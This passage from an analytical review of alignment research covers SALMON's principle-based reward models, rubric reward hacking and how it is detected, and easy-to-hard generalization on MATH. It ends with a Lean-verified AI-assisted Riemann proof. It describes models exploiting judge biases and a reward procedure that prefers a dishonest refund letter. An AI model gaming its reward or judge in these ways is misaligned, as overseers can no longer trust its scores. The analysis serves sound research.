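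The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. If both figures cover the same prompts, the two verdicts conflict on at least 64% of them. AI judges have biases, so their verdict without the rubric can't be treated as a true measure of quality. But a few borderline cases are unlikely to explain a disagreement this large, and SALMON's one-sentence principles leave out far more than a medical rubric does.

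Other researchers have worked on detecting exploits sooner. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge so they could observe when a model began to exploit them. They also explored an AI agent that looks for that moment in the training logs, which is close to the automation Sun's footnote proposed. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair a rubric's defects before training starts.

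*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to measure reward hacking during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses, and a growing gap between their scores is a warning. To reduce reward hacking, the method randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so the model has no fixed target to exploit. SALMON may have had some of the same protection because it randomly chose three principles for each prompt, but this random choice causes problems when the principles have to express values.

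### How SALMON settles a conflict

Sun's group wrote the principles themselves. In SALMON's limitations section, they call for ethicists and other stakeholders to help refine the principles, and admit that balancing conflicting ones can have unexpected results. They also acknowledge that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes conflict, but none of the lists ranks its principles.

Conflicts first arise when the model labels the preferences that train SALMON's reward model. In symbols, the preference score for responses A and B under a principle $k$ is

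$$d_k = \log P(\text{A} \mid k) - \log P(\text{B} \mid k)$$

where $P(\text{A} \mid k)$ is the probability that the model picks A when asked to judge by that principle. A positive score favours A and a negative one favours B. Of the principles drawn at random for a prompt, the one with the largest score, ignoring the sign, decides the label:

$$k^* = \arg\max_{k \in K} |d_k|$$

Here $K$ is the set of principles drawn. If the procedure has turned a principle into its opposite, the sign of its score flips.

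Suppose a user has broken a new lamp and wants a refund. Response A is a persuasive letter claiming that the lamp arrived broken. Response B suggests telling the shop the truth and asking for a goodwill discount. In this invented case, A scores +1.8 on a helpfulness principle and −1.2 on an ethics principle. Since 1.8 is larger than 1.2, the dishonest letter becomes the preferred response.

The scores measure the model's confidence in each comparison, not whether helpfulness matters more than ethics. A score of 1.8 means that the model assigns odds of about six to one that A is more helpful, and −1.2 means odds of about three to one that B is more ethical. The procedure treats confidence as importance, so a serious harm that the model detects only weakly can be outweighed by a difference in style that it detects with high confidence. The procedure chose A without anyone deciding that a refund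 was worth a lie, and it would have chosen B if the random draw had included ethics but not helpfulness.

SALMON's figures suggest that harm would often be the weaker signal. The labelling model's choice of the more harmless of two responses matched the human choice only 54.3% of the time, close to guessing, compared with 68.4% for helpfulness. The finished reward model reached 71.2% on harmlessness under safety principles, but it had already reached 70.3% after pre-training on human preferences.

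A good reply to this objection is that the labels teach the reward model to follow whatever principles appear in its input, including reversed ones. In Sun and colleagues' example, the ethics principle is reversed, so the less ethical response is meant to win. The developer can then choose the real values when reinforcement learning begins.

But SALMON also drew principles at random at that stage, three at a time from a list of 14. If each were equally likely to be drawn, the ethics principle would appear for only about one prompt in five, though SALMON deliberately used it more often for prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. For an ordinary request like the refund letter, the reward model would usually have only its earlier training to rely on. When ethics and helpfulness did appear together, the reward model received the instruction that a good response should "meet all of the above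 criteria", although a single principle had determined each of its training labels.

SALMON also says that customized principles can reduce false refusals, in which an assistant turns down a harmless request, but its experiment does not show this. Sun's team removed the safety principles, trained LLaMA-2-Chat for 100 steps, and reported that its score on the chat test MT-Bench rose from 6.88 to 6.95. The paper does not report the number of refusals or check whether the model became more willing to answer harmful requests.

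### Rules that people can read

RLHF also hides trade-offs. Annotators rarely record why they prefer one response to another, and nobody can read a million such choices as a statement of values. SALMON's advertised 31 principles, by contrast, fit on a few pages, and anyone can dispute them.

Faults in the written principles are easy to find. The ethics principle forbids endorsing "risky activities", which on a plain reading includes mountaineering. The reversed version of "Concise" describes a response that avoids the task, which is evasive rather than long-winded. One harmlessness principle, used only in a side experiment, requires the assistant to keep learning from feedback, but a single response can neither meet nor violate that requirement. Such faults would be much harder to find in a collection of preference labels, so it is useful that the principles can be read.

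Reading the rules does not reveal how they will combine. The ten principles used for labelling include both "Concise", which asks for brevity, and "Comprehensive", which asks for extensive detail. Which one prevails depends on which principles are sampled and on the labelling model's confidence. The advertised list of 31 omits some of the ten, including "Concise", and also omits the rule against self-praise. Anyone inspecting the value specification would need all of these rules, plus the worked examples, the sampling rates, the bonuses and the labelling model itself. Much of the specification has moved from annotators' judgements into these components, which makes it easier to reproduce but not always easier to see.

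Developers can write priorities down. In the image project, Sun and colleagues told crowdworkers to choose the more honest response first and to consider helpfulness only when honesty did not separate the two. Rubrics can do something similar with numerical weights. In the version that *Rubric Dropout* uses, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $c_k$ is 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. If helpfulness has a weight of 1 and ethics a weight of 3, a refund letter that is helpful but unethical earns 0.25, and an honest but less helpful reply earns 0.75. People may object to the 3, but they can see it.

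Priorities seem to help reward models too. When Yu and colleagues varied the wording of their principles, clear priorities and structured rules generally improved accuracy. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts with one long principle that ranked several conflicting aims, including refusing harmful requests and not rejecting safe ones. After training, the model refused slightly fewer safe requests and still refused most unsafe ones, often with a constructive alternative. This is evidence that a model can follow a stated ranking, but it doesn't settle who should write the ranking. The writer can also leave out something important, as the medical rubric shows.

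Anthropic's research offers some support for training on written values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found that training older Claude models on documents about their constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, improved their behaviour in quite different situations. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits. Sun's principles include very little explanation of why the model should follow them. In SALMON's reinforcement learning, only the reward model receives the principles, while the assistant receives only the prompt and learns from the score. Neither of Sun's papers on principles tested whether the assistant would apply the same values in an unfamiliar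 situation.

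## Does the easy-to-hard result reach beyond human supervision?

A written principle helps only if a person or a model can tell whether a response meets it, and on hard enough problems people may not be able to. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, proposed training a reward model on easy problems, where human supervision is reliable, and then using it to judge attempts at hard ones. This depends on checking a solution being easier than finding one. The alignment researcher Jan Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described supervising AI on hard tasks as in some sense equivalent to supervising an AI smarter than people, so a method that worked on hard tasks would be very important.

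### Easy problems with answers, hard problems without

The experiments used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Sun's group treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and trained on these problems with solutions and answers. It treated levels 4 and 5 as hard, and the method was meant to use only the questions from these levels. The test set, MATH500, has 500 problems from all five levels. The base models were the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a language model for mathematics.

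A generator fine-tuned on the easy solutions writes the attempts, and a reward model scores them. Outcome reward models are trained on whether the final answer is right, while process reward models are trained on a label for every step. Sun and his co-authors also trained a reward model on both kinds of data, and it gave their best re-ranking results.

To re-rank, they sampled many solutions to each problem. Majority voting picks the most common final answer. Weighted voting adds up the scores behind each answer instead:

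$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} \;\prod_{j} p_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer of solution $i$, and $p_{ij}$ is the reward model's probability that step $j$ of that solution is correct. Multiplying these probabilities means that one bad step gives the whole solution a low score. For example, steps scored 0.98, 0.98 and 0.10 have a product of about 0.10.

In one level 5 problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to go down a hallway, so the hallway is 10 metres long. Of the sampled solutions, 99 gave 10, but 139 gave 36 because of a mix-up between hours and seconds, so majority voting picks 36. Weighted voting adds up the solutions' scores and correctly picks 10, which totalled 23.7 against 11.3 for 36.

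The scores can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Sun's group tried this with PPO, a standard algorithm, and with iterative DPO, which repeatedly trains the model to prefer the better of two sampled solutions.

### Reinforcement learning mostly solved more easy problems

In the abstract, the 7b model scores 34.0% on MATH500 after reinforcement learning, and the 34b model scores 52.5% with 1,024 re-ranked samples per problem. The table splits the 7b results by difficulty.

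| Training of the 7b model | Questions | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | Easy | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| PPO, easy answers | Easy | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Iterative DPO, easy answers and step scores | Easy | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| PPO, easy answers and step scores | All | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Iterative DPO, easy answers and step scores | All | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |
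| PPO, true answers to all problems | All | 50.8% | 13.4% | 31.2% |
| Iterative DPO, true answers to all problems and step scores | All | 47.9% | 12.2% | 29.2% |

The percentages imply that MATH500 has about 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones. Fine-tuning alone solved 105 easy and 39 hard problems, while the best reinforcement learning runs solved 128 and 42, a gain of 23 easy problems and 3 hard ones. The gain on hard problems is 1.1 percentage points, about half a standard error, so the 34.0% score is little evidence of progress on them. This is a reading of the paper's tables, and no outside critic appears to have published it.

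The hard questions may not have contributed anything either. Iterative DPO reached 34.0% when trained on easy questions alone. Adding the hard questions, scored by the reward model, cut its hard accuracy to 10.7%, below where it had started. PPO did better with all the questions than with only the easy ones, but that comparison also added step scores, so it can't isolate the effect of the questions. With a different dataset and a weaker starting model, PPO with step scores on all questions solved seven more hard problems and 41 more easy ones.

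Sun and colleagues emphasise that supervision on easy problems alone can beat training on the full dataset. Their model scored 34.0%, against 33.0% for the best earlier model, a difference of five problems. Their own runs with full supervision look weak. Giving PPO the true answers to hard problems as well as easy ones lowered its accuracy on hard problems from 15.3% to 13.4% on one dataset and from 14.1% to 10.7% on the other. The training recipe is a more likely cause of these drops than the added answers.

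*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) describes one way this can go wrong. Some reinforcement learning methods compare several attempts at the same problem, and if every attempt fails, all receive the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. Training directly on problems that a model had failed 64 times brought little or no improvement. The version of PPO that Sun's group used works somewhat differently, but a generator that solves 15% of hard problems will still receive few rewards on them. Forgetting is another possible cause. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), prolonged training on hard problems made models more likely to solve previously unsolved problems at least once in 128 attempts, but they forgot how to solve easier ones. Sun's reinforcement learning results count a single answer per problem, so they would not show that kind of gain.

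Later experiments have found hard problems more useful. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compares models trained on one difficulty level at a time and finds that training on levels 4 and 5 gave the best results across all levels. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) makes a more direct comparison on 1,758 hard problems. Step scores from a judge that never saw the answers raised MATH500 accuracy by 1.9 points (95% interval 0.2 to 3.8), but using the answer key did better. This supports Sun's idea that a reward model can help where answers are missing, but not the suggestion that it works better than having the answers.

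### Re-ranking gives the stronger evidence

Re-ranking helped about as much on hard problems as on easy ones, even though the reward model was trained only on easy problems. The next table shows the results for the combined reward model with 1,024 samples. Each arrow goes from the majority voting result to the weighted voting result.

| Generator | Reward model | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
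| 7b | 7b | 56.8% → 63.2% | 19.2% → 24.1% |
| 7b | 34b | 56.8% → 66.5% | 19.2% → 27.8% |
| 34b | 7b | 68.5% → 72.7% | 26.4% → 30.7% |
| 34b | 34b | 68.5% → 74.4% | 26.4% → 32.6% |

Sun and colleagues write that weighted voting has a more pronounced advantage on harder tasks. This is true in relative terms, as the 34b pair solved 23% more hard problems and 9% more easy ones. In percentage points, however, its gains were almost the same, 6.2 on hard problems and 5.9 on easy ones, and the 7b pair gained less on hard problems than on easy ones. Still, weighted voting helped the 34b pair solve about 16 more hard problems, compared with three more for reinforcement learning. The third row may matter most for oversight because it shows that a small reward model improved the answers of a generator nearly five times its size.

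The gain depends on human labels more than the headline suggests. These reward models were trained on PRM800K, a dataset in which people labeled individual solution steps. With machine-generated step labels, weighted voting raised the 7b model's accuracy on hard problems only from 22.3% to 23.4%.

The result also depends on voting. If the highest-scoring of the 1,024 solutions is chosen instead, the 34b pair solves 27.0% of hard problems, barely more than majority voting, and does slightly worse than majority voting on easy ones. With a 7b reward model trained only on step labels, the highest-scoring solutions are correct on 15.7% of hard problems, compared with 19.2% for majority voting, which uses no reward model. Sun and his coauthors suspect over-optimization, which is related to the reward hacking seen in chat models. With enough samples, some wrong solution will happen to score very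 well. Voting reduces the effect of such flukes, but it only works when many solutions end in the same short answer, so it can't be used for tasks like essay writing.

Re-ranking also cannot find a solution that the generator never produces. Sun's group reports that for many level 5 problems, none of the samples was correct.

### Was human supervision really limited to easy problems?

Sun's group did use answers to hard problems when choosing which model to keep. Reinforcement learning produces a series of checkpoints, and the group selected the one with the highest accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels. They used the same scores to decide when to stop training. This timing matters because one of their methods began to deteriorate in its third round. Researchers would have no such scores to detect deterioration on problems that no one can solve.

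The demonstrations came from stronger models. GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, and ChatGPT wrote those in MetaMath. The paper calls them simulated human demonstrations. Because they covered only easy problems, they didn't reveal the answers to hard ones, but a model that can solve much harder problems may write a clearer solution to an easy one. Sun and colleagues suggest that the higher-quality ChatGPT data can teach principles of problem-solving as well as a format.

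People can solve every problem in MATH. Scoring the experiment required an answer key, so this is a fair way to simulate missing supervision, and probably the only practical way to start. But the abstract describes "a promising path toward AI systems that advance beyond the frontier of human supervision", while the experiment covers only the gap between level 3 and level 5 of school competition problems. It doesn't show whether a reward model stays reliable over a much larger gap in difficulty.

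### How far easy training carries

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, had found encouraging results at about the same time, without a reward model. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model gets from easy data:

$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}$$

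Suppose a model's accuracy on hard questions is 50% without training, 70% after training on hard data and 66% after training on easy data. Easy data then recovers 80% of the gap between no training and training on hard data. For LLaMA-2-70b, given examples in its prompt, easy data recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on six measures of difficulty. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college-level subjects.

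Hase's team explains this as drawing out knowledge the model already has, much as a short prompt can draw assistant-like behaviour from a base model. If that is right, easy examples can show a model how to use what it learned about college physics from human text, but they can't supply knowledge that was never in the text.

Sun's own results are consistent with this, and they complicate the claim that reward models generalize better than generators. A 7b generator fine-tuned only on easy problems solved slightly more hard problems than one fine-tuned on the full dataset (14.9% against 13.7%), so there was hardly a gap for a reward model to close. The 34b generator did worse without hard training data, scoring 32.2% overall instead of 35.4%.

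The most direct published criticism comes from Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, who write that Sun's paper and several others "may have overestimated" generalization between difficulty levels. They object to difficulty ratings based on human judgement, and estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models instead. Their model, borrowed from educational testing, is

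$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

where $\theta$ is a model's ability and $\beta$ a question's difficulty. A model has an even chance when the two are equal, and a 12% chance when the question is two units too hard. Kordi's team sorted six datasets into ten bins by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one bin at a time and tested them on the others. Models did best on bins close to the one they had trained on. As the distance grew, the benefit shrank, and sometimes the model ended up worse than before fine-tuning.

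This criticism only partly applies to Sun's paper. Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned generators and didn't test reward models, which are the subject of Sun's main claim. Their complaint about human difficulty ratings is also weak here, because the 7b model solved 44% of easy problems and 15% of hard ones, so MATH's levels do track what is hard for it. The finding about distance is more serious, because the hardest problems in Sun's easy set are close in difficulty to the easiest ones in the hard set.

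Other studies have found a similar decline. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) suggests that fine-tuning on easy data helps less as problems get harder. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on levels 1 and 2 of a set of mathematics problems helped with level 3, but in one test accuracy on level 5 stayed at 3%. *POPE* (2026) reports that mixing 256 easy problems with 256 hard ones sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the model then levelled off below one trained on hard problems alone. These studies also trained generators, so a reward model might generalize further, but nobody has shown that it does across such a large gap in difficulty.

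Kordi's group also says that Sun tested a narrow set of skills. Sun and his colleagues had partly answered this with APPS, a collection of programming problems. They trained a 34b generator and an outcome reward model on introductory problems, then tested them on harder ones. With one answer per problem, the generator passed all the tests on 18 of 300 interview-level problems and 1 of 100 competition problems. When the reward model chose among 16 answers, the numbers rose to 32 and 3. A perfect judge would have reached 55 and 8 with similar sampling. The interview result extends the finding beyond mathematics, but the competition numbers are too small to support a conclusion. In their conclusion, Sun and colleagues list as limitations the specific model sizes and datasets, the focus on reasoning tasks and the need for more research on robustness.

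### Gains from meaningless rewards

A higher MATH500 score after reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the reward taught the model anything. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the evidence, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on this test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One explanation is memorisation. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, the model could complete the rest word for word, or nearly so, for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B could do this for only 3.8%. Researchers have also attributed the gain to a quirk of the training algorithm that amplifies existing habits, or to the strength of the starting model, and the dispute is still open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using random rewards to measure what a model can already do.

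Sun's results may not have this problem, because Llemma descends from LLaMA-2, and in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) random rewards did little for a Llama model or made it worse. But Sun's group reports no run with random rewards, so the share of the 5.2-point gain that came from accurate reward-model scores is unknown. Re-ranking doesn't have this weakness, because it leaves the generator unchanged and random scores would on average change the majority vote little.

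### Answers that can be checked, and values

Mathematics and code have definite tests of success, but values mostly don't. People who agree that a doctor shouldn't lie to patients may disagree about how much to tell a dying patient who hasn't asked, and more reasoning won't necessarily settle the disagreement. A reward model trained on clear moral cases could confidently extend them to this one, but there would be no answer key to check its judgment against. Sun's method might still help with part of the job, such as catching a false step in an argument or a faulty calculation in medical advice. The MATH and APPS experiments don't test whether a model has the right aims, or what it should do when its aims conflict.

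Sun and colleagues named the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, as an example of hard tasks without known solutions. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, now has a proof, which the number theorist Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's model Claude and announced on 20 November 2026. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof has no known link to Sun's method.

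No learned reward model certified this proof. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explained, Alpöge released it without a paper, as code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four checks for AI-generated proofs eight days earlier, and 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) describes how the Lean community carried them out:

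- Alpöge had proved the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, which specialists had examined repeatedly.
- Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines themselves and exported identical proof files.
- Two separate tools confirmed that no one had altered a definition or slipped in an extra axiom.
- In case Lean itself had a bug, people ran the 61.6-gigabyte export through independently written checkers. One of them, nanoda, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

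The day after the announcement, two organisations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed the proof. A proof checker applies the same fixed rules to a school exercise and to the Riemann hypothesis, so it doesn't have to generalize from easy problems to hard ones. People still had to get the statement of the theorem right, but mathematicians had agreed on it long before, whereas there is no agreed statement of what an assistant should value.
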